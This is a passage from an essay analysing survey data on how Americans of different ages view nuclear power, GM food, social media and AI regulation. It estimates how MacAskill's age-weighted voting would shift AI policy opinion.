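| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using nuclear energy, 2025 | 64 | 62 | 61 | +3 |
| More emphasis on nuclear power, 2026 | 40 | 51 | 44 | −4 |
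| A nuclear plant in their area, 2026 | 50 | 48 | 39 | +11 |
| Fracking, 2025 | 39 | 42 | 51 | −12 |
| More emphasis on wind power, 2026 | 61 | 53 | 52 | +9 |

The differences between the youngest and oldest groups on both general questions about nuclear power were small enough that chance could easily explain them in surveys of this size. But young adults were more willing to have a plant nearby, with 47% opposed, compared with 59% of people 55 and older (Gallup, *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026).

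Other polls find older people slightly more supportive of nuclear power. In ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025), 78% of people 65 and older supported converting retired coal plants to nuclear power, compared with 71% of those aged 18–24. The gap is wider among Republicans. Pew Research Center found that 75% of Republicans 65 and older favoured more nuclear plants, compared with 61% of those under 30. If age makes no difference overall, as Gallup found, then among people who aren't Republicans, the young must be more supportive than the old.

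Support for nuclear power has also swung widely. In Gallup's series it was 57% in 1994, 46% in 2001, 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Support has recently risen in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022.

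Fracking (pumping fluid into rock to release oil and gas) shows a clearer age gap, with young people more cautious than their elders. Young people are also the most supportive of wind power. Both industries have grown rapidly this century, so newness alone can't explain these views. Concern about the climate is a more likely reason. So is party affiliation, since 81% of Republicans but only 15% of Democrats favoured fracking. If the youngest group had 18 points more Democrats and 18 points fewer Republicans than the oldest, that alone would produce a 12-point gap in support (0.18 × 66). The real party difference is probably smaller, but it could still account for much of the observed age gap.

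### Genetically modified food

In 2016, younger adults were more likely than older adults to think that genetically modified (GM) food was worse for their health, according to Pew Research Center's *Younger generations stand out in their beliefs about organic, GM foods*. Nearly half of adults under 30 held this view, according to Gizmodo, compared with 39% of all adults, according to Courthouse News (2018). Younger adults were also more likely to consider organic produce healthier than conventional produce (61% of those under 30, compared with 45% of those 65 and older).

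Young people can be more cautious than their elders about a technology and still be wrong about its dangers, as their worry about GM food shows. In a Pew survey from the previous year, 88% of scientists had said that GM food was safe to eat.

Within three years, Americans as a whole were about as worried about GM food as young adults had been in 2016. The share of all adults who thought it was worse for health rose to 49% in 2018 and was 51% in October 2019, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020).

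But young people don't seem to avoid GM food more than older people do. In a YouGov survey of Americans, the share who said they don't buy it rose with each older generation, from 30% in Generation Z to 46% in the Silent Generation. Most people under 30 in 2016 were millennials, so the generation that had been unusually worried about GM food was less likely to avoid it than older generations were.

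Millennials may have changed their minds, or YouGov's opt-in panel may have attracted unusually relaxed ones. People may also buy food they think is slightly unhealthy because it is cheap, or because they don't read the label. Whichever explanation is right, a survey of what young people buy would have been a poor guide to their beliefs about the risks.

### Social media

Social media is the clearest case of a technology that people both use and criticise. In early 2026, YouGov asked how technology in general had affected people's lives. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to say it had harmed their sleep (52% against 38%), their attention span (49% against 35%) and their self-esteem (30% against 16%). As social media has become more familiar, distrust of the companies behind it has grown. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 78% of adults thought these companies had too much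 political power, up from 72% in 2020.

Young adults are nevertheless somewhat less likely than older ones to want more regulation of social media. YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) gives results by age for a question, asked repeatedly of its opt-in panel, about which industries should be more or less regulated. In August 2025, 54% of adults under 30 and 71% of those 65 and older wanted social media to be more regulated. By March 2026, the shares were 68% and 78%. Each gap alone could be due to chance, but the average gap of about 14 points slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 11 points.

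In both surveys, more than half of the youngest group wanted more regulation. People may want rules for a product they use every day partly because they trust themselves more than they trust others. In YouGov's survey on technology, 90% of Americans trusted themselves at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, but only 57% said the same of individual people in general. A woman who believes that she can handle social media but most teenagers can't could reasonably keep using it and still vote for restrictions.

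### Which industries do people want to regulate?

In February 2023, 57% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, the same share as for social media and less than the 64% for pharmaceuticals. By September 2024, the share for AI had risen 15 points and was the highest of any industry listed, while opinion on most other industries had barely changed, according to YouGov (2024). The share for AI was almost the same in August 2025, at 71%.

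These are the percentages in the youngest and oldest groups who wanted more regulation of selected industries in March 2026:

| Industry | 18–29 | 65+ | Age gap (18–29 minus 65+) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptocurrency | 52 | 77 | −25 |
| Banking and finance | 43 | 63 | −20 |
| Internet services | 35 | 54 | −19 |
| AI | 75 | 90 | −15 |
| Utilities | 46 | 61 | −15 |
| Social media | 68 | 78 | −10 |
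| Technology | 62 | 61 | +1 |
| Cars | 42 | 29 | +13 |
| Food and beverage | 62 | 49 | +13 |
| Consumer electronics | 47 | 32 | +15 |
| Agriculture | 37 | 21 | +16 |
| Fashion | 33 | 11 | +22 |
| Dairy | 43 | 17 | +26 |

Each respondent saw only a random selection of industries, so the sample for each industry included about 175 people under 30 and 125 people 65 and older. If the design effect was about 2, as the weights in the August survey imply, the margin of error for the gap between these age groups is about 16 points when opinion is evenly divided and about 12 when it is as lopsided as on AI. The gaps on cryptocurrency, banking, internet services, fashion and dairy are clearly larger than the margin of error. The gap on AI is only slightly larger, and surveys of random samples found almost no age gap on whether government does enough to regulate AI.

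Young people wanted more rules than the oldest group did for dairy, fashion and agriculture, so the negative gaps in the table don't reflect a general dislike of regulation. Their answers on food and farming also fit their old suspicion of GM food, though the question didn't mention it. The two groups gave almost identical answers about "technology" as an industry, so young people don't favor lighter rules for technology in particular either.

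However, part of the pattern may come from careless answers. The shares in the table range from 33% to 75% among the young, but from 11% to 90% among the old. Random answers would narrow the range in this way, making the young look more lenient than they are about industries that nearly everyone wants regulated and stricter than they are about those that hardly anyone does.

Suppose that 15% of the youngest group answered at random. Two of the six options were for more regulation, so a third of random answers would be too. If the other 85% held the same views as the oldest group, 81% of the youngest group would choose more regulation for AI (0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 33) and 14% would choose it for fashion (0.85 × 11 + 0.15 × 33). Random answers would then account for 9 of the 15 points on AI, but only 3 of the 22 on fashion. Some real differences in both directions therefore probably remain, though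 the real gap on AI could be quite small.

### Does familiarity make people less afraid?

Psychologists have long suggested that people see less risk in things they know well. Young people usually adopt new technology first, so on this theory they should fear it less at first, and the gap should close as older people get used to it.

GM food doesn't fit the pattern of familiarity reducing worry. Pew Research Center found in 2016 that 50% of people who had heard or read a lot about GM food thought it was worse for health, compared with 20% of those who had heard nothing. Worried people may seek out news on the subject, so the news may not have caused their worry, but it hadn't reassured most of them either. By contrast, among people with a high level of general science knowledge, the share who considered GM food unhealthy rose by only one point between 2016 and 2018, to 38%, Courthouse News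 reported.

Other technologies don't fit the theory much better. Support for more nuclear plants rose from 43% to 59% between 2020 and 2025, although Americans had gained little new experience of them. Only three reactors opened in the United States over the previous decade, while eight shut down, according to Pew Research Center. Demand for regulating AI grew while chatbots became familiar. The age gap in concern about AI did narrow, as the theory predicts, but only because young people became more worried.

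The theory fits the answers to the industry question somewhat better. Older people were more lenient than the young about farms, dairies and cars, which they have lived with longest, and stricter about cryptocurrency, AI and the internet. But they were also stricter about banks and utilities, which are also familiar to them. Perhaps they worry most about industries that could cost them their savings or raise their bills, which would explain their views on banks, utilities and cryptocurrency, but not AI.

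### Are older people more averse to risk?

Another common view is that people become more risk-averse with age. A 70-year-old who loses her savings or breaks a hip has less time to recover than a 25-year-old. If this made people wary of technology in general, older people should be more cautious than younger people about nearly every technology.

Older people were more cautious than the young about living near a nuclear plant and buying GM food, and were more likely to avoid cryptocurrency. But they were more favourable to fracking, less likely in 2016 to believe that GM food was unhealthy, and saw less need to regulate carmakers.

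Age may still affect people's taste for risk despite these exceptions, but someone who dislikes risk has to decide which risk to avoid. An older person may support fracking because she fears high heating bills more than polluted water, so her caution leads her to accept a technology that a younger person opposes. Even if older people are more averse to risk, we can't tell from that alone which technologies they will want to restrict.

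### Do people keep the fears of their youth?

According to a third theory, people form their political attitudes in their teens and early twenties and mostly keep them. Nuclear power is a good test because its two most famous early accidents were seven years apart, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. People who were 15 to 25 at the time of either accident are about 55 to 72 in 2026.

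The best evidence comes from Denmark, where nuclear power was a political issue until 1985 and became one again in 2022. In *Atomkraft, ja tak?*, Hedegaard and Kongshøj compared a 2022 survey with Danish election studies from 1979 and 1981. They found signs that Danes who were in their formative years during the earlier debate were still especially critical of nuclear power about four decades later.

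The effect was strongest among people in that generation who were left-wing or worried about the climate. Younger Danes with the same outlook were much less opposed to nuclear power, because they had grown up hearing it debated as a possible answer to climate change.

The American results partly fit this account. People 55 and older are the age group most opposed to a nuclear plant in their area, and the Danish result could explain why young Democrats seem keener on nuclear power than older ones. But people 55 and older favour nuclear energy in general about as much as the young do, and older Republicans are among its strongest supporters. An accident in someone's youth seems to have a lasting effect on their views mainly if their politics already inclined them to see it as a warning.

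Accidents don't always change opinion much. Gallup finished one of its polls five days before the disaster at Japan's Fukushima plant began in March 2011, and found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. A year later the share was still 57%. Support did not reach its lowest point in the series until 2016.

If the theory holds for AI, people now leaving school and looking for their first jobs could still distrust it in old age. But it will take decades to find out, and young adults' attitudes to AI haven't settled yet.

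### Is there a general age effect?

A general difference in caution would look like the gap between men and women, which varies in size but is nearly always in the same direction. Pew found that 74% of American men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants in 2025, and in an earlier survey men were keener than women in 18 of 20 places worldwide. Women are also less inclined to buy GM food and more negative about AI, and YouGov found them somewhat more likely than men to want more regulation of industry.

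The age gap changes direction even when pollsters ask about the same kind of decision. In random samples from 2026, older Americans were more opposed than young adults to a nuclear plant in their area, but less opposed to a data centre. The idea that age affects attitudes to each technology differently explains the evidence better than a general tendency for young people to be bold or older people to be careful.

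## Would giving younger voters more weight make AI policy more cautious?

Giving younger Americans' votes more weight would do little to change how cautious AI policy is. Even if the youngest voters had six times the weight of the oldest, most poll results on AI would move by less than 4 points, some towards caution and some away from it. Young adults worry about AI, but mainly about its effects during their own working lives, and few voters treat AI as a priority.

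### MacAskill's proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed such a scheme in *Age-Weighted Voting* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who haven't been born can't vote, so politicians have little reason to look after them. But generations overlap, so MacAskill suggested giving younger voters more power, with weights that fall roughly in line with the years a voter has left:

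| Age | 18–27 | 28–37 | 38–47 | 48–57 | 58–67 | 68+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of one vote | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

According to figures he added later, this weighting would lower the age of the median American voter from 55 to 40. He argued that it would also be fair, because everyone would pass through every weight in turn, and people who die young would lose less of their lifetime voting power than they do now. MacAskill found the idea interesting but wanted much more investigation before endorsing it.

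MacAskill expected giving younger voters more weight to bring only a weak benefit for the very long run, since it lengthens political horizons by a decade or two. He thought the case was stronger for dangers from advanced AI and synthetic biology, which he expected within decades. Americans will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death at a rate of at least $3 million per life saved. At that rate, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3,000 to each person, or just over $1 trillion to 350 million people. He suggested that if governments spend far too little on such risks, short-sighted politics could be the reason.

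That calculation values every life equally, regardless of age. It suggests that governments neglect the interests of older people too, so older voters having fewer years to lose can't fully explain the neglect. Voters may not believe in the danger, or politicians may think only about the next election, and a younger electorate would not automatically change either.

Several people who replied to MacAskill doubted that young voters would use the extra power well. One pointed to laboratory studies in which older people were more patient about money. MacAskill answered that those studies covered delays of months, while political decisions have effects over decades. He bet that a 21-year-old would be more likely than a 60-year-old to prefer $100 in 40 years to $10 next month. Others expected politicians to try to win young voters with promises such as cancelling student debt, or thought that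 older people learn from experience which promises fail.

Philosophers have also questioned whether giving younger voters more weight is fair. Gosseries (2022), in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, examined two arguments for giving older people's votes less weight and found neither conclusive. *Too old to vote?* argues that a commitment to equal influence can't reliably justify this, and in some realistic circumstances might require giving older citizens more weight.

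### The objection from enthusiasm for technology

MacAskill's post does not discuss the objection that young people like technology too much to regulate it. If that is true, giving younger voters more weight would increase one of the risks it was meant to reduce.

For the objection to hold, three things would have to be true:

- Young people are keener on AI than older people, and will remain so for as long as the scheme operates.
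- Their enthusiasm leads them to oppose safeguards, and not just to use AI more.
- The difference between age groups is large enough for the new weights to change what politicians do.

Young Americans were clearly less worried about AI than their elders until 2024, but McClain and Park found the gap nearly gone by 2026. Fortune (2025) said young people's fears about AI and work reversed the usual assumption that they are naturally optimistic about technology. The history of nuclear power, genetically modified food and social media also does not suggest that each new generation will favour whatever is new. Enthusiasm for AI is only weakly linked to opposing safeguards, since heavy users are only slightly less likely than non-users to say that government has done too little.

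Young voters could fear AI more than older voters do and still vote for looser rules, because they are less willing to put public protection ahead of innovation and less supportive of regulation than older people who see the same amount of risk. The effect on policy would depend on the size of these differences and how much the weights magnified them.

### Reweighting the polls

We can estimate the effect by averaging the age groups' answers, weighting each group by its share of the adult population multiplied by its voting weight. Americans aged 18–29 are about 20% of adults, those 30–49 are 33%, those 50–64 are 24% and those 65 and older are 23%. With equal votes, this method reproduces the published totals of the Pew and Annenberg polls to within a percentage point.

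Take a simple scheme with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from the youngest group to the oldest. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, the shares saying that government had done too little to regulate AI were 74%, 64%, 67% and 70%. The weighted result is

(0.20×4×74 + 0.33×3×64 + 0.24×2×67 + 0.23×1×70) ÷ (0.20×4 + 0.33×3 + 0.24×2 + 0.23×1) ≈ 68%,

the same as with equal votes.

MacAskill's age brackets differ from the pollsters', so his weights have to be averaged within each polling bracket. The under-30 group, for example, has ten ages with a weight of 6 and two with a weight of 5, for an average of about 5.8. The three older groups average about 4.3, 2.5 and 1.2. Under his scheme, adults under 30 would have 34% of the voting power instead of 20%, and those 65 and older would have 8% instead of 23%.

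For the Fox News poll of May 2026, Balara reported results for only the youngest and oldest groups. We can work out the average for the two middle groups from the totals in Fox News (2026), where 78% of voters called AI regulation urgent and 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation. If 69% of the youngest and 84% of the oldest called it urgent, the middle groups must have averaged about 79%. The table assumes that both were at that average.

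| Answer | Equal votes (%) | Weights 4, 3, 2, 1 (%) | MacAskill's weights (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2021) | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2024) | 50 | 47 | 47 |
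| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2026) | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| Regulating AI is urgent (Fox News, May 2026) | 78 | 76 | 76 |
| Protect the public, even if it slows innovation (Fox News, May 2026) | 80 | 77 | 77 |

The changes are small because MacAskill's weights move the total by only about a sixth of the gap between the youngest and oldest groups, assuming opinion rises or falls in even steps from one age group to the next. A 20-point gap, the largest Pew has recorded on concern about AI, would move the total by a little over 3 points. Moving it by 10 points would take a gap of about 60.

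The effect is small even after allowing for sampling error. On Annenberg's question about regulation, the new weights raise the total by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The assumption about Fox News's middle groups also makes little difference. If urgency rose steadily with age, the weighted figure would be about 75% instead of 76%. Fox News polled registered voters, who are a little older than adults in general, but using the age mix from the Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll (2026) of registered voters gives the same results to the nearest point.

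The figures most favourable to the objection come from the AI Policy Institute's online poll, in which support for a bill requiring safety tests was 37 points lower in the youngest group than in the oldest. Applying MacAskill's weights to the age mix of registered voters would lower total support from 69% to 63%. That is a real loss, but the bill would keep a clear majority. The young people in the poll were also suspiciously unlike those in random samples.

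These calculations assume that everyone votes, but older people are more likely to vote. The University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* cites an estimate by the polling firm Ipsos that people 65 and older were almost twice as likely to vote as those under 25 in Britain's 2024 election. If turnout among the youngest Americans were half that of the oldest, the weights would move the total by a little under a fifth of the age gap instead of a sixth. The weights might also encourage more young people to vote, which would strengthen the effect slightly.

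MacAskill answered doubts about young voters' judgement by saying that the scheme would make the median voter 40 years old, not 20. This helps his side less on AI, because people aged 30–49 have been the least likely to say that government has done too little. But the median voter theorem, which he relies on, concerns the person whose opinion is in the middle, who may not be middle-aged. Politicians who court that voter would change their position only if the new weights moved the middle of opinion. If three-quarters of the public wants something with or without the weights, the median voter wants it either way.

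Weighting would, however, make the electorate's views less stable. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by about 2 points with equal votes, but would have risen by about 5 with MacAskill's weights, because the change was concentrated among the young. Someone who replied to MacAskill had similarly argued that averaging across generations smooths out the peculiarities of each, while his scheme would give most of the power to one generation, and to a new one every 20 years or so.

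### Are young adults worried about the long run?

Most of the harms young adults expect from AI would affect them soon. In the Harvard poll of adults under 30, more people saw AI as a threat to their job prospects than said the same of outsourcing (48%) or immigration (31%), according to Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America* (2025). Balara found in a December 2025 Fox News poll that 54% of voters under 30 expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years, compared with 33% of those 65 and older. Annenberg asked about the next ten years in its questions on creative work and the environment, which showed some of the widest age gaps.

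The longest period covered by the main American surveys on AI is 20 years, in Pew's questions about society and jobs. Someone who is 25 now will be 45 by then and probably still working. The only evidence on longer periods is YouGov's 2023 finding that young people stood out most for fearing the end of humanity within ten years, which is not what we would expect from people with a longer stake in the future.

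Fears about near-term harms can still make policy more cautious about distant ones, since a law that delays powerful AI systems to protect jobs also gives researchers more time to make them safe. But many remedies for lost jobs would not limit what AI companies build. In Jain's poll, voters said that if AI caused the widespread problems people fear, they would support measures as far-reaching as a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, either of which could satisfy a worried graduate. The same voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already used most.

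### Concern for people centuries ahead

MacAskill listed whether younger people have more future-oriented views as an open question. The surveys since then suggest that they do, but only slightly.

The charity analysts SoGive asked 502 people in Britain whether it is morally better to save one person today or some number of people who will exist 500 years from now (*Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, 2019). When the number was 1,000, 18% consistently chose the one person today. That share rose with age to 35% among people aged 55–64, then fell at older ages. Chance is unlikely to explain the peak, even allowing for the number of age groups compared. But the fall after it doesn't fit the theory that people stop caring about the future because they will not see it, since the oldest should then care least.

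The pattern almost vanished when SoGive asked about principles. Age had no significant correlation with agreeing that future generations are equal in moral importance to people alive now. It had a weak correlation (0.17) with agreeing that people in need now should come first, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers. On average, respondents agreed with both statements even though the two are in tension, so some people were probably agreeing with whatever sounded decent. The respondents came from an online panel, and the first sample was not designed to represent the country.

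*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, surveyed between 1,084 and 1,298 people in each of Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019. Its index of concern combined three questions: how often respondents think about people not yet born, how much they care about those people's quality of life, and whether they would accept a lower standard of living for their sake. In all four countries, older people were slightly less concerned than younger people with the same gender, education, income and family situation.

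Having a child at home was associated with more concern everywhere, by about as much as being two or more decades younger. This supports another suggestion in reply to MacAskill, that parents should get extra votes. MacAskill's scheme would partly do this by accident, because it would raise the share of voting power held by people aged 30–49, many of whom have children at home, from 33% to 41%.

Concern for future generations did not consistently translate into support for policies. In Sweden and Spain, older respondents were less supportive of measures to reduce global warming or the national debt for the benefit of future people, but in South Korea they were more supportive. Trust in institutions mattered about as much as concern for future generations, because people who distrust government doubt that its policies will work. The study included nobody over 65 in Sweden and Spain, over 54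 in South Korea or over 50 in China, so it left out the people who would lose the most voting power.

In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, the philosopher Tyler John reviewed other evidence and concluded that young people's votes are not noticeably more far-sighted. John first looked at studies of discounting, which measure how much less people value a reward the longer they have to wait for it. Five studies found that older people discount more, six found that they discount less, and three found no relationship. Most used delays of under a year, as MacAskill had complained, but the three that looked at least ten years ahead also disagreed with one another.

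Evidence on policy choices is more relevant, and it shows small differences at most. In an analysis of 305 Swiss referendums that John describes, a 20-year-old was 10 per cent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote in favour of the environment. In an American experiment, 1,213 people considered a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and cut benefits for 5 or 40 years to avoid larger losses later. Age had no discernible effect on their answers. People were less willing to support the reform when they doubted that it would work or that future politicians would stick to it. Ritchie's *How big is the generational divide on climate change?* also found that the generations differ much less in belief and concern about climate change than people imagine.

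Americans may already be concerned about future generations. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked 499 Americans how many future generations elected officials should consider when making laws. The average answer was 16 generations, or about 400 years, while a separate sample guessed that other Americans would say 13. The respondents came from an online panel, and giving a high number committed them to nothing. Still, if the average voter already says that government should look four centuries ahead, a younger electorate could hardly add much support for the principle.

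None of these studies asked people of different ages what they would give up to prevent human extinction. Asking about saving people who will live in 500 years is a poor substitute, because preventing extinction also saves everyone alive today, so someone with no interest in the far future could still strongly favour it.

### Would young people vote on AI?

Giving younger voters more weight would have little effect on AI policy if they voted based on other issues. Only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues. The share was only slightly higher among those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (about 7%, or 2 in 27) than among everyone else (about 5%, or 4 in 73).

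Perhaps people who expect extinction feel that nothing can be done, or that no candidate offers a choice. Some may have said "likely" without really believing it. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and he compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls gave little sign of how much this would hurt Republicans.

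No published figures show whether AI matters more to young voters than to old ones. Young people also have other concerns. In Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 37% of adults under 30 named inflation as their most urgent economic priority, far more than named any other. Among voters of all ages in the May Fox News poll, 58% chose the cost of living as the most important economic issue and 8% chose jobs, which are young people's main worry about AI.

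Giving younger voters more weight would have little effect even if they were much more likely than older voters to prioritize AI. Suppose that 12% of voters under 30 put AI among their top issues, compared with 5% of everyone else. With equal votes, people who prioritize AI would hold 6.4% of the voting power. With MacAskill's weights, they would hold about 7.4%.

Organised groups can have more influence than you would expect from such numbers, and some campaigners for AI rules are very young. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice, now called Encode, in 2020 while at school. Its first campaign opposed a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with assessments based on algorithms. In 2024 it co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill,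 but the governor vetoed it.

This shows that some young people care enough about catastrophic AI risk to organise, and that the same activists can shift their focus from present harms to future ones. It is weak evidence of what their generation thinks, because activists are unusual at any age and older people run similar campaigns. But extra voting weight might make politicians readier to listen to a group that claims to speak for the young. If so, the scheme could affect AI policy more through lobbying than through the opinions measured in polls.

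### The case for and against expecting more caution

Giving younger voters more weight could make AI policy more cautious because young people are growing more wary of AI. They are now the most pessimistic age group about its effect on the country and the most opposed to data centres and military uses. If AI makes first jobs scarcer, they would have a strong reason to vote for slowing it down, and AI could quickly become a priority for them. The middle-aged voters who would also gain influence are often parents, who say they care more about future generations. A government that had to answer to these groups might delay the most powerful systems.

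However, older voters are more likely to call AI regulation urgent and to accept slower innovation for the sake of safety. Young people fear for their work and money, and governments can address those fears without making AI safer. Young people's views have also changed too fast to rely on. Most importantly, most Americans of every age already want more regulation than they have, so a shortage of young voters is probably not what is holding it back.

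The second case is stronger, but it gives little support to the technology objection, because the same calculations show that a younger electorate would not be much less cautious either. MacAskill's proposal has to be judged mainly on other grounds, such as fairness or its effect on pensions, schools and the climate.

John's alternative would use young people's longer lives without assuming that they are already far-sighted. He proposes an assembly of randomly chosen citizens under 40 that would advise government on the long term. Thirty years later, a new assembly would judge how well the advice had turned out and set the original members' pension bonuses accordingly. This incentive has a serious weakness for catastrophic AI risk, because members who approved a gamble that might destroy humanity could be judged only if humanity had survived. The bonus could therefore reward recklessness,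 unless the later assembly also penalised risks that happened to do no harm.
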